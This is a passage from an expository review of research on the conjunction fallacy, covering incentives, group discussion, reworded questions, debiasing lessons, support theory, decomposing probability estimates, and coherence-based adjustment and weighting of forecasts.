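| After talking in pairs | 48% (56 people) | 13% (38 people) |
| After talking in threes | 26% (39 people) | 10% (48 people) |

Money and discussion each helped, and together they brought the error rate down to about one in ten. Charness and colleagues concluded that the conjunction fallacy is "of no serious concern for economics", since people who make important decisions usually have something at stake and can consult others. The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because everyone in it saw both statements. The forecasters in Istanbul each estimated the chance of a single scenario, so even with money at stake or a colleague to consult, they would have had no second statement to compare it with.

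The effect of pay is also in dispute. Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues offered 75 students entry to a $35 lottery if they answered correctly. Of these students, 37% made the error, compared with 44% of students who had no incentive, a difference that could be due to chance. Because a lottery ticket might be too weak an incentive, they then gave 72 students six problems each, one student at a time. Some earned $3 for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. For one of these groups, the experimenter sat beside the student holding a stack of dollar bills and paid on the spot. That group made errors on 56% of its answers, compared with 46% for students with no pay or feedback, and nobody's performance improved over the six problems.

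These groups had only about 12 students each, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but an effect as large as the one in Santa Barbara should have been at least partly visible. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict. The Santa Barbara students chose between two statements, and being told that one of them is correct may hint that the answer is a matter of logic. Ralph's raters put a number on each of three statements, which looks less like a logic puzzle.

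Charness and colleagues found that deleting the word "single" from the description of Linda reduced errors about as much as paying people did. Without the word, the error rate for unpaid people working alone was 36% instead of 58%. Paying them lowered it to 28%, a much smaller effect than payment had when the word was included. With the word removed, groups of three made errors 12% of the time when unpaid and 6% when paid.

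Discussion had a more consistent effect than pay, with larger groups doing better in every version. But groups did worse than they would have if anyone with the correct answer always convinced the rest of the group. In that case, if 58% of people get the problem wrong alone, about 34% of random pairs (0.58 × 0.58) and 20% of trios would get it wrong. Without pay, 48% of pairs and 26% of trios did. In five of the 28 unpaid pairs, only one person gave the right answer, so at least some people heard the right answer from their partner and were not convinced.

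Charness and colleagues suggest that trios gain more than pairs because someone who sees the answer needs to persuade only one other person before the third goes along. The experiment had only 13 unpaid trios and 16 paid ones, and members of a trio influence one another, so 39 answers from 13 trios carry less information than 39 answers from people working alone. The drop in errors from pairs to trios is therefore less certain than the number of participants makes it seem.

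## Showing and teaching the relation between sets

Putting "bank teller" beside "feminist bank teller" helps only people who notice that the first group contains the second. Question writers can make this easier to notice by adding an option that makes the larger group hard to misread, or by explaining groups and subgroups before people answer. Researchers have used the added option mainly to find out what people think the question means, and the explanation to find out whether people can learn to avoid the error.

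### Adding the missing alternative

Tversky and Kahneman's "whether or not" wording discourages people from reading "Linda is a bank teller" as excluding feminists, but it may also suggest that Linda is a feminist. A question writer can instead keep "Linda is a bank teller" unchanged and add a third option, "Linda is a bank teller and is not active in the feminist movement". Readers who still take "bank teller" to exclude feminists will see two options with the same meaning, which should make them reconsider. The third option also shows that there are two kinds of bank teller and that the shortest option covers both.

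Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004) used this control in *The conjunction fallacy*. Hertwig and colleagues describe one of their problems. People read that Scandinavia has the highest percentage of people with blond hair and blue eyes in Europe, although every combination of hair and eye colour occurs there. They then imagined 100 Scandinavians picked at random and said which group was the largest:

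- people with blond hair
- people with blond hair and blue eyes
- people with blond hair but without blue eyes

Everyone in the second and third groups also belongs to the first, so neither can be larger. Yet 61% of people broke the conjunction rule, with 46% choosing the second group and 15% the third.

The wording is unlikely to explain this result. The question does not use the word "probable", and it asks about 100 people instead of one. "Blond hair and blue eyes" describes a single kind of person, so few readers would take it to mean everyone with either feature. When Tentori, Bonini and Osherson asked them, most participants also understood that a person with blond hair and blue eyes has blond hair.

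The 15% who chose blond people without blue eyes are puzzling, because the text had just linked the two features. If they were answering carelessly, some of the 46% probably were too. The 46% also does not measure how many errors the third option prevented, which would require comparing the same question with and without that option.

In a second study, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson had people divide money between a component and the two conjunctions that make it up. They told people that both events had to happen for a bet on a conjunction to pay. A bet on the component wins whenever a bet on either conjunction would, so there is no reason to put any money on a conjunction. On average, 76% of people bet on one anyway. The cruder mistake of putting more money on a conjunction than on the component was less common, appearing in only three of ten comparisons. Some people may have split their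 money because they generally avoid staking everything on one outcome.

### What people take "and" to mean

Hertwig and colleagues, who defend the misunderstanding account, suspected that asking for the largest group had caused many of the errors in the Scandinavian problem. They gave a German version to 76 people at a summer camp in Sweden and asked them to estimate the size of each group instead. On average, people estimated that 56 of the 100 Scandinavians had blond hair, 48 had blue eyes and 40 had both. Only 13 people (17%) broke the conjunction rule.

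Hertwig and colleagues compare this 17% with the earlier 61%, but the 61% includes people who chose the blond group without blue eyes, and the 17% does not count errors about that group, so 46% is the fairer comparison. Part of the drop from 46% to 17% probably comes from asking for numbers, since people also make fewer errors on the Linda problem when they give estimates instead of rankings.

The estimates were still not coherent. The numbers of blond people with and without blue eyes should add up to the number of all blond people, but the average estimates were 40 and 30, which make 70, while the average for all blond people was 56. Some people must have kept each group smaller than the whole without noticing that the two groups together were too large.

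In another experiment, Hertwig and colleagues tested whether people take "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone in either group. Each of 119 people in Berlin made one estimate about 100 women like Linda. They then shaded the group they had estimated on a diagram of two overlapping circles, one for bank tellers and one for active feminists.

| What people estimated | People | Average | Median |
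|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 30 | 7.1 | 5 |
| Feminist bank tellers | 30 | 8.4 | 4 |
| "Bank tellers and active feminists" (everyone) | 59 | 21.8 | 7 |
| The same, by people who shaded the overlap | 45 | 10.2 | 5 |
| The same, by people who shaded both circles | 14 | 59.1 | 68 |

The average for the "and" phrase was 14.7 higher than for bank tellers. Among people who shaded the overlap, the gap was only 3.1, which could be due to chance. The 14 people who shaded both circles therefore account for about four-fifths of the conjunction effect.

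The shading is an imperfect guide to what people had in mind when they made their estimates. Some of those who judged "feminist bank tellers" shaded only part of the overlap, to show that the real group was smaller than the drawing implied. Someone who had written 60 may have shaded a large area because 60 is a large number. Hertwig and colleagues reply that nobody had an estimate to defend, since a person who judges one item can't contradict herself, but people might match a drawing to a number without trying to defend it. The fact that 27 of the 59 people asked the experimenter what "and" meant is better evidence that the phrase is unclear.

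This misreading cannot explain the 85% error rate on the 1983 Linda problem, as Hertwig and colleagues acknowledge. That problem described one woman as a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, which nobody would read as "one or the other". The misreading also does not explain why the clearer "and are" wording failed to lower estimates in the 2021 replication.

In *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, Tentori and Crupi (2011) report two new experiments that again tested how people read "and", with results that contradict those of Hertwig and colleagues. They add that there are now ways to control for misreadings of the component, of "probable" and of "and", and that none of these controls has made the error disappear.

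### When "and" suggests a cause

"And" can also suggest that one thing leads to another, as in "the lights were off and I couldn't see". Hertwig and colleagues looked for this reading in a problem adapted from Sides and co-workers. They asked eighty students in Berlin which of two statements was more probable. One was that the percentage of adolescents who smoke would fall by at least 15% by a certain date. The other was that the tobacco tax would rise by 5 cents a cigarette and the percentage of adolescents who smoke would fall by at least 15%. Sixty-four students (80%) chose the conjunction.

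The students then ranked four versions of the conjunction by how well each matched their understanding of it. One was the original sentence, and the others replaced "and" with "and then", "and therefore" or a phrase saying that the tax rise caused the fall.

| Version that matched best | Chose the conjunction | Chose the component |
|---|---|---|
| The original "and" | 29 | 14 |
| "And then", "and therefore" or a stated cause | 35 | 2 |

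The 37 students who preferred one of the other three versions made 35 of the 64 errors. If misreading caused all 35, it would explain 55% of the errors. But 29 of the 43 students who preferred the plain "and" (67%) also chose the conjunction. If the other 37 would have erred at that rate anyway, about 25 of them would still have chosen the conjunction, and misreading would explain only about 10 of the 64 errors, or 16%. The true share could be anywhere between 16% and 55%, and it applies only to problems in which one event could cause the other.

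Students may have picked a version that justified their earlier choice. To check, Hertwig and colleagues asked another 50 students to rank the versions without judging any probabilities, and 54% of them also preferred a version that mentioned time or cause.

The causal reading changes which probability people estimate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the tax will rise, and a 27% chance that smoking will fall enough if the tax rises. The probability of both is 0.30 × 0.27, or about 8%. Someone who thinks of the tax rise as a cause may answer 27%. Hertwig and colleagues asked 49 students for the probability of both events and another 49 for the probability that smoking would fall enough if the tax rose. The average answers were 26.1% and 27.0%. In a second problem, about dental insurance, the averages were 59.6% and 59.1%.

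Tentori, Bonini and Osherson had already argued that such an explanation only shows how people arrive at the error, and that anyone who wants coherent probabilities should not answer a question about both events with the probability of one given the other. Hertwig and colleagues reply that inferring a cause is a sensible way to understand ordinary speech, and that experimenters are responsible for asking clearly. The dispute over blame matters little to someone who needs a usable number, because 27% is the wrong figure for the probability of both events either way. Adding the missing alternative would not obviously help, since a reader can still take "the tax rises and smoking falls" to mean that the tax causes the fall.

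### Lessons about sets

A researcher can teach people the rule instead of changing the question. Agnoli and Krantz did this in 1989 with a lesson that used circle diagrams to show how one group lies inside another. Truong (2022) reports in *Transfer Success on the Linda Problem* that people who had just taken the lesson made conjunction errors about 44% of the time on the Linda problem and similar problems, compared with 73% for people who had not. Truong also reports that two later studies found similar improvements.

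Agnoli and Krantz had told people to apply the lesson to the problems. Truong, then a master's student at York University in Toronto, wanted to know whether people would use it without being told. He adapted the lesson, which took about 20 minutes, and gave it online to people aged 18 to 25. Some heard beforehand that the lesson would be relevant later, and read a reminder to use it just before the Linda problem. Others got neither prompt. A control group read a text about the 1920s instead of the lesson. Everyone then did other tasks, including a memory test for word pairs, before reaching the Linda problem, which appeared among unrelated reasoning problems.

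| Group | Conjunction errors with diagrams in the lesson | Conjunction errors with text only |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson and prompts | 44% (86 people) | 41% (90 people) |
| Lesson without prompts | 65% (96 people) | 59% (88 people) |
| No lesson | 84% (93 people) | |

The lesson reduced errors by about 22 percentage points without prompts and about 42 points with them, so roughly half of the benefit depended on telling people to use what they had learned. The results were similar among the 280 people who passed stricter checks on attention and prior knowledge.

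The groups may not have been fully comparable. Truong assigned people in stages, and the control group was about a year younger on average. People who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers also did better on the Linda problem, but the effect of the lesson remained after adjusting for those scores.

The diagrams made no clear difference, and the text-only groups did slightly better. With about 90 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate advantage for either version. Still, the result counts against the idea that people need to see the circles. Reading that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller may be enough to make them picture one group inside the other.

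### A five-minute explanation

In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) tested whether a much shorter lesson changed people's first reactions or only their answers after reflection. One of their problems describes Emery, who is 30, has studied robotics and likes AI. The four options are that he is a cashier, an international pop singer, a cashier and a cheerleader, or a cashier and a computer hacker. People tend to choose the cashier and computer hacker, although he is more likely to be a cashier.

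Each person answered every problem twice. Before the first answer, they memorised a pattern of four crosses in a grid, and then had five seconds to choose an option. In a pilot study without a time limit, people had taken 8.5 seconds on average before training. The pattern and the deadline were meant to make careful reasoning difficult. The same problem then appeared again with no time limit.

A group of 46 people solved three practice problems and read an explanation after each, while 54 others solved the problems without explanations. The explanation gave the right answer, the common wrong answer and the reason the wrong one is tempting. It then stated that some cashiers are hackers and others are not, so the cashiers who are hackers are a subgroup of all cashiers. It contained no equations or diagrams, and the lesson took less than five minutes. Before and after the practice problems,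 everyone answered four problems of the Emery type, with different characters each time.

| Conjunction errors | Before the practice problems | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, first answer | 84% | 40% |
| Explanations, final answer | 96% | 37% |
| No explanations, first answer | 85% | 82% |
| No explanations, final answer | 90% | 86% |

The explanations cut errors by more than half, and fast answers improved almost as much as slow ones. The share of problems that people got right in both their fast and slow answers rose by 51 percentage points, while the share they got wrong at first and then corrected rose by only 9. So most people who learned the rule no longer had to correct themselves. However, 35% of the group kept making the error throughout.

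Boissin and colleagues think five minutes is too short to teach the conjunction rule from scratch. They suggest that people already know it in some form and learn from the explanation when it matters. This agrees with the 1983 interviews, in which students noticed that one statement contained the other but did not see why that should decide the answer.

Boissin and colleagues discuss the possibility that people learned a trick instead of the rule, such as picking the single statement that also appears in the most tempting conjunction. An even simpler trick, never choosing an option with "and" in it, would have avoided every error, because the best answer was always a single statement. This was also true of the control problems, which replaced "a cashier" with "a computer hacker" and which people mostly solved before and after the lesson. Avoiding "and" can lead to a wrong answer when the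 single statement is not part of the conjunction. For example, it can be reasonable to think that Emery is more likely to be a cashier and a hacker than an international pop singer. To test whether people learned the rule, a researcher could include some problems in which a conjunction is the best answer.

Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Adieu Bias*, translated the training into French and tested 147 native speakers in France, nearly all with university degrees. In one session of about an hour, the training group had short lessons on three kinds of problem, including the conjunction problem. Averaged over the three kinds, correct first answers rose from 38% to 83% in the training group and from 33% to 39% in the control group. Correct final answers rose from 52% to 84% with training and hardly changed without it. The pattern was similar for each kind of problem, and the gains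 were close to those of English speakers in an earlier study with the same design.

### New kinds of problem

People who had Boissin and colleagues' training on conjunction problems did no better on two other kinds of reasoning problem than people who had not had it. One problem asks what place you are in after you pass the car in fifth place in a race. (The answer is fifth, but many people say fourth.) The other asks about Jo, who was picked at random from 996 women and 4 men and whose description suggests a young man. Another group learned to solve problems like the one about Jo, and they did no better on conjunction problems or the race question.

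Truong found much the same. On most of his other problems, people who had taken the lesson did about as well as those who had not. This is some evidence that the lesson did not simply make people more careful, which would have helped them on all the problems.

A lesson that does not help with a puzzle about a race could still be useful to someone who mainly needs to judge conjunctions. It matters more whether the lesson helps with conjunctions that look different from the examples. Boissin and colleagues gave people new characters but kept the layout of the problem the same, and Truong used only the Linda problem. Neither study shows how trained people estimate percentages, or how they judge conjunctions in which one event seems to cause the other, as in the tobacco problem. Boissin and colleagues note that they did not design their lesson to carry over to other problems, and that earlier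 research suggests ways to encourage this, such as teaching with analogies.

### Two months later

Boissin and colleagues invited the people who had received explanations to return after two months, and 41 of the 46 did. They answered new problems in the same format before receiving any further explanation. Their final answers were wrong 95% of the time before the original lesson, 37% just after it and 66% two months later. Their first answers were wrong 87%, 37% and 57% of the time.

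People had therefore lost about half of the improvement in their final answers and about two-fifths of that in their first answers. Boissin and colleagues describe the effect as robust and lasting, and people did still do much better than before the lesson, but two-thirds of their final answers were wrong again. The effect of training on problems like the one about Jo lasted better. Correct final answers on those problems rose from 53% to 87% with the lesson and were still at 81% two months later.

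A second round of explanations brought conjunction errors back down to 34%, about the same rate as after the first round. Most people who had not benefited from the first round did not benefit from the second either. Anyone relying on training would have to repeat it, and would still need another remedy for the people it does not help.

Only the trained group came back at two months, so there is no untrained group to compare them with. Practice alone is unlikely to explain their results, since it reduced errors by only about four points in the original control group. But some of the trained participants may have remembered the unusual format, with its grid of crosses, and the right answer with it.

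### Slowing people down without teaching them

If people make the error because they answer too quickly, making them think for longer might be enough. Marshall and Meins tested this with 76 psychology students, who solved some problems silently and then others while thinking aloud.

Some of the problems were about people, like the Linda problem, and others were about poker chips. In one chip problem, a single player has two blue chips and eight red ones in a bag, and wins by drawing a blue chip. A team of two wins only if both members draw blue. One member has the same mix of chips as the single player, and the other has eight blue and two red. The single player has a 20% chance of winning, and the team has a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8). Of the students working in silence, 72% judged the team more likely to win.

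Thinking aloud reduced errors on the problems about people from an average of 2.11 out of 3 to 1.82. On the chip problems the average went from 1.87 out of 4 to 1.72, a drop that could be due to chance. Marshall and Meins conclude that people rely on quick judgements of resemblance when they think about people, but perhaps not when they think about chips.

The reduction for people was small, and thinking aloud may not have caused it. The silent problems always came first, so the students had more practice by the time they thought aloud, and the two sets of problems described different characters. The three silent problems had error rates of 67%, 74% and 68%, and the three spoken ones had rates of 65%, 68% and 49%. Most of the drop comes from the last spoken problem, which was about a woman named Lisa and may have been easier.

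The results of Boissin and colleagues also suggest that extra time alone does little to reduce errors. Before any explanation, people made errors on about 85% of their fast answers and on more than 90% of their slow ones. Without the rule in mind, they used the extra time to settle on the option that fit the description.

### Unprompted judgement

In daily life, nobody reminds people of the conjunction rule just before they need it. The lesson without prompts in Truong's experiment comes closest to this situation, and 62% of those who took it still made the error. Even they had taken the lesson earlier in the same session, and some may have guessed that it was meant to help with the later questions. In the two-month retest, people had far more time to forget, but returning to the same researchers and the same type of question could have reminded them of the rule.

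All of these trials also showed people the component and the conjunction together, so a trained person only had to remember which one to choose. Someone who sees only "a cashier and a computer hacker" has to think of "a cashier" unprompted, and none of the trials tested whether training makes people do that. A researcher could test it by training two groups and surveying them some weeks later, in a survey unrelated to the training. One group would estimate how many of 100 people like Emery are cashiers, and the other how many are both cashiers and computer hackers.

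## Asking for the probability of each part

In the 1983 health survey, conjunction errors fell from 65% to 31% when the form asked for a figure for each part. People then did not have to think of the parts on their own.

A form can use these figures to check whether a person's answer about the conjunction is possible, or to calculate the conjunction's probability so that nobody has to estimate it. The check needs less information than the calculation.

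### Limits and products

Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 70% chance that a builder will finish her kitchen by June (A) and a 60% chance that he will stay within budget (B). If 100 such jobs went as she expects, 70 would finish on time and 60 would stay within budget. No more than 60 could do both. At least 30 would have to, because only 30 jobs finish late, and even if all of those stay within budget, the other 30 jobs within budget must have finished on time. P(A and B) therefore lies between 0.3 and 0.6. In general,

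P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

where a negative number on the left counts as zero.

If the homeowner puts the chance of both at 65%, she has made a conjunction error, which can be detected by comparing 65% with 60%. This check needs no assumption about how punctuality and cost are related, but it is loose, since answers as different as 35% and 60% both pass.

To get a single figure, the form has to ask for a conditional probability, which is the probability of B given that A is true. If she thinks that 80% of the jobs that finish on time also stay within budget, then 56 of the 70 do both. This is the product rule:

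P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

Multiplying her two original figures, as if A and B were independent, gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. That is 14 percentage points too low, because a well-organised builder tends to do well on both. For a longer claim, each new probability has to be conditional on all the earlier parts, so the third is P(C given A and B).

Asking for P(A), P(B) and P(B given A) also makes it possible to check whether the answers are consistent. If P(A) is 0.7 and P(B) is 0.6, then P(B given A) has to be between about 0.43 and 0.86. Someone who answers 0.9 gets 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for P(A and B), which is higher than her own estimate for B. So a conjunction error can occur even if a computer does the multiplication correctly.

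### How people combine the parts

People who know the probability of each part often combine them badly, as most of Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues' students did when given both figures. Nilsson and colleagues ran two experiments with marbles to test the accuracy of people's estimates as well as their coherence. They could compare the estimates with true probabilities, which the Linda problem doesn't provide.

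In the first experiment, 29 students in Basel watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes, each with its own mix of solid and striped marbles. They then estimated the chance of drawing a given kind of marble from one box, and the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes. After a second round of draws, their estimates for single boxes were more accurate, and their estimates for pairs followed the true order more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.41 to 0.62. But the estimates for pairs had not come down. They were still about 17 percentage points too high, and about half of the students' answers were still conjunction errors.

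Nilsson and colleagues then tested a memory aid. Another 41 students each saw 100 marbles from each of four boxes and estimated the share of coloured ones. For 20 students, the computer left these estimates on the screen next to the boxes while they judged 15 pairs. The other 21 had to remember them.

| | Estimates from memory | Own estimates on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate for pairs | 20 points | 8 points |
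| Correlation with the true probabilities | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction errors | 58% | 41% |
| People whose answers fitted a weighted average better than a product | 18 of 21 | 10 of 20 |

The difference in conjunction errors could be chance, but the gains in accuracy were larger than chance would explain. The weighted average in the last row comes from the averaging account, with a weight of 0.8 on the less likely part. For boxes with 25% and 85% coloured marbles, the chance of drawing two coloured ones is 21%. The weighted average gives 37%, which is above the 25% for the first box alone.

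The aid did not help everyone avoid conjunction errors. In the last of three rounds, eight of the 20 students with the aid made errors on fewer than 10% of the pairs, while six made them on more than 90%. Those six were the most consistent from one round to the next. Students who multiplied became more accurate with their estimates in view, but students who averaged became more consistent at averaging and made more conjunction errors than averagers without the aid. A form that shows the parts and leaves people to combine them will therefore not help those who use the wrong rule. Having a computer multiply avoids this problem, provided the form has collected the right conditional probability. Multiplying the separate probabilities was correct in these experiments because the boxes were independent.

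### Parts of a claim and ways it could happen

Breaking a claim down may raise its judged probability rather than lower it. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Their central claim is that "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" will seem more probable than "death from an accident", although the two mean the same. They call listing the cases in this way unpacking.

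In the theory, each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of one description against its alternative is

support for the description ÷ (support for the description + support for the alternative)

Suppose "an accident" has a support of 2 and "natural causes" a support of 6. The judged probability of an accident is then 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. If naming kinds of accident raises their total support to 4, the probability rises to 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. If the question instead names kinds of natural cause, raising their support from 6 to 9, the probability of an accident falls to 2 ÷ 11, or 18%.

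In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) asked 59 junior doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. One group gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other group's list also named appendicitis and two further diagnoses. "None of the above" averaged 50% on the short list, but on the long list the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which cover the same possibilities, added up to 69%. The probability of gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

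Those two figures are close to an even split of 100% among the listed options, 33% each for three options and 17% each for six. Decision analysts call the influence of the chosen categories partition dependence, and *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* links it to a bias towards giving every category an equal share. An even split doesn't fully explain the answers here, since "none of the above" got half the total on the short list.

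Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying later within a year, living between one and ten years, or living more than ten years. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%, although exactly one of the four has to happen. The excess disappeared when there were only two outcomes. One group of medical students in Toronto gave the same man a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay, and another group gave him a 21% chance of dying during it, for a total of 99%. Each physician had compared one named outcome with alternatives that nobody had spelled out, and the students' answers suggest that the physicians' excess did not come from a general habit of overrating whatever they were asked about.

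Splitting a claim into parts that must all be true differs from listing ways it could come true or ways it could fail. The table applies all three methods to the claim that the builder will finish the kitchen by June and within budget.

| What the form asks about | How the figures combine | Usual effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Things that must all hold: he finishes by June, and he stays within budget if he does | Multiply | Lower than if people combine the parts themselves |
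| Separate ways it could come true: nothing goes wrong, or something does and he fixes it cheaply | Add | Higher |
| Separate ways it could fail: he finishes late, or he finishes on time but overspends | Add, then subtract from 100% | Lower |

Multiplying the probabilities of the parts lowers the estimate by arithmetic, while listing possible failures lowers it by drawing attention to them. Neither guarantees a better estimate. A homeowner who already thinks too badly of her builder will move further from the truth if she lists everything that could go wrong. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities described in similar detail, and suggest that spelling out the alternatives may reduce overconfidence. Tversky and Koehler report that the excess is smaller when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities, so counts may help here too.

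### Accuracy of estimates built from parts

The most direct test of whether multiplying the parts improves a forecast found no benefit. Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, had 36 people forecast real events, including compound ones. The researchers also calculated forecasts for the compound events from people's separate estimates, including conditional ones. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, so events given a 70% chance, for example, came no closer to happening 70% of the time. They were also no better at distinguishing events that happened from events that did not. With 36 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but its results make a large one unlikely.

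*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) found a clear gain in accuracy from a different kind of calculation. In its two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, both directly and by way of a related event. The homeowner could use the same method to estimate whether her kitchen will be ready by June. If there is an 80% chance that the tiles arrive on time, an 80% chance that the kitchen is ready if they do and a 30% chance if they don't, the probability that it will be ready is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. The students' calculated answers were more accurate than their direct ones, and changed less when they took the questionnaire again. The calculation appears to have cancelled out random errors and produced fewer extreme answers.

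That benefit may not carry over to conjunctions. The tile calculation is a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.3, so an error in one figure only partly affects the answer, and errors in opposite directions offset each other. In a product, a proportional error in any part carries through in full. If two figures are each off by about 10% at random, their product is typically off by about 14%. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a general formula that gives the random error of a calculated estimate based on the characteristics of its parts. An analyst can use it to work out in advance whether splitting a question will reduce the error.

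Most of the other evidence concerns quantities, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. People can estimate these directly or by multiplying estimates of smaller quantities. Armstrong and co-workers concluded in 1975 that multiplying parts usually improves accuracy and seldom harms it. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested 280 people on ten problems, randomly assigning them to estimate directly or from parts. The table gives the typical factor by which people missed the correct answer on six of the problems, so 2 means an estimate of half or twice the correct answer.

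| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct estimate | Built from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

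Building an estimate from parts improved accuracy for five of the six very large quantities, three of them by more than chance would explain. It reduced accuracy for three of the four small ones, though only the loss on Argentine immigrants was larger than chance would explain. MacGregor and Armstrong think people lack a feel for very large numbers and replace them with more ordinary ones. Three-quarters of the direct guesses about car accidents were below about 1.5 million, whereas people who worked from smaller quantities didn't have to think in millions until the end.

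Very small probabilities may cause similar trouble. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of a one-in-100-million chance of dying from botulism, but did not test small probabilities. If the pattern holds, calculating from parts should help most with rare, unfamiliar conjunctions and do little for those people already estimate well.

### When the parts make an estimate worse

MacGregor and Armstrong set out three conditions for success. The target should be hard to estimate, people should be able to estimate each part with a smaller relative error, and the errors in the parts should not all tend in the same direction.

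The question about Argentine immigrants failed on the second and third. People's estimates of each part varied as much as their direct guesses, so splitting the question had not made it easier. The middle half of the direct guesses spanned a factor of 10, compared with nearly 140 for the answers calculated from the parts.

Small errors in the same direction compound when the parts are multiplied. If two parts are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The effect is larger in longer chains. Suppose a project has five steps, each with a 95% chance of success given the ones before, so the whole project has a 77% chance. A cautious judge who says 85% for every step gets 44% for the project, which is 33 points too low even though each step is only 10 points too low.

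Another common mistake is to treat a part as necessary when the event could happen without it. A homeowner who wants a new kitchen by June might multiply the chance that the tiles arrive in April by the chance that her builder is free in May. If she could buy other tiles or hire another builder, the product covers only one way of getting the kitchen by June, so it is too low even if both figures are accurate. Using P(B) instead of P(B given A) in the product rule also gives too low an answer when A makes B more likely.

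### Adjusting incoherent estimates

A computer can change a person's estimates just enough to make them coherent, instead of replacing them with a calculation. The usual method finds the coherent set of estimates closest to the original, measuring distance by the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The homeowner who gave 0.70 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.65 for both would end up with 0.70, 0.625 and 0.625. The same repair improved Ben's estimates of bank tellers.

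Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, applied the method to 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts read about a man living in a fictional region with four tribes. They knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it, such as speaking a certain language or having a job. They then gave the probability that the man belonged to each tribe. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but their totals averaged 154% in one half of the sample and 177% in the other. When the same analysts judged whether he came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two probabilities added up to nearly 100%, as support theory predicts.

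Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. The closest coherent figures are 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. Adjusting the estimates this way reduced the analysts' average error from 0.23 to 0.15, or by 35%. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, 61% below the original error. Mandel and colleagues measured error against the answer from Bayes's theorem, assuming that the characteristics are independent within each tribe.

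The size of these gains is weak evidence of the analysts' skill. When Mandel and colleagues applied the same adjustment to random numbers, the error fell by about as much, from 0.33 to 0.21. The adjustment corrects the total without changing the order of the hypotheses, and the analysts' figures contained very little information about which tribes were more likely than others.

Half the analysts had used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that intelligence agencies teach, in which an analyst rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. These analysts were much better than the others at recognising which characteristics were useful but, as with the marbles, their final probabilities were no more accurate, and if anything slightly less so. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared this method with another that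 breaks Bayes's theorem into separate judgements. Neither improved accuracy, but adjusting and averaging the estimates afterwards improved it substantially.

### Giving coherent judges more weight

A computer can also use incoherence to decide whom to trust. When it averages several people's estimates, it can give less weight to those whose figures needed a larger adjustment. One common formula is

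weight = e^(−β × distance)

where e is about 2.718 and β sets how severely the formula punishes incoherence. Mandel and colleagues used β = 5. An analyst who answered 50% for all four tribes would be a distance of 0.5 from coherence, and would get about 8% of the weight of a perfectly coherent analyst. In their study, weighting did slightly worse than a plain average of the adjusted figures.

It has worked better elsewhere. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) collected extra judgements so that they could both adjust and weight people's answers. This improved on a plain average by up to 30%. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) used nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election,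 and found that weighting added to the gain from adjustment.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed the 2013 data to test how much the weights help once every answer has been made coherent. In those experiments, 58 students judged four linked statements on each of 60 topics. The statements on one topic were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. Weighting cut the average error by up to 21% compared with equal weights. In a second data set, in which 2,858 people worked out probabilities from given figures, it cut the error by up to 38%. Both figures are the best results from many combinations of formula, severity and group size.

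Weighting worked best when people judged the four statements far apart. Thirty of the students judged one statement on each of the 60 topics before returning to any topic, while the other 28 judged all four statements on a topic in a row. Collins and colleagues explain that someone who knows who walked on the moon first will be coherent even after 60 other questions, while someone who is guessing probably will not. When the statements appear together, even someone who is guessing can make the numbers add up. Asking for the probability of each part alongside the conjunction therefore helps people to be coherent, but it also makes their coherence a weaker sign that they know the answer.

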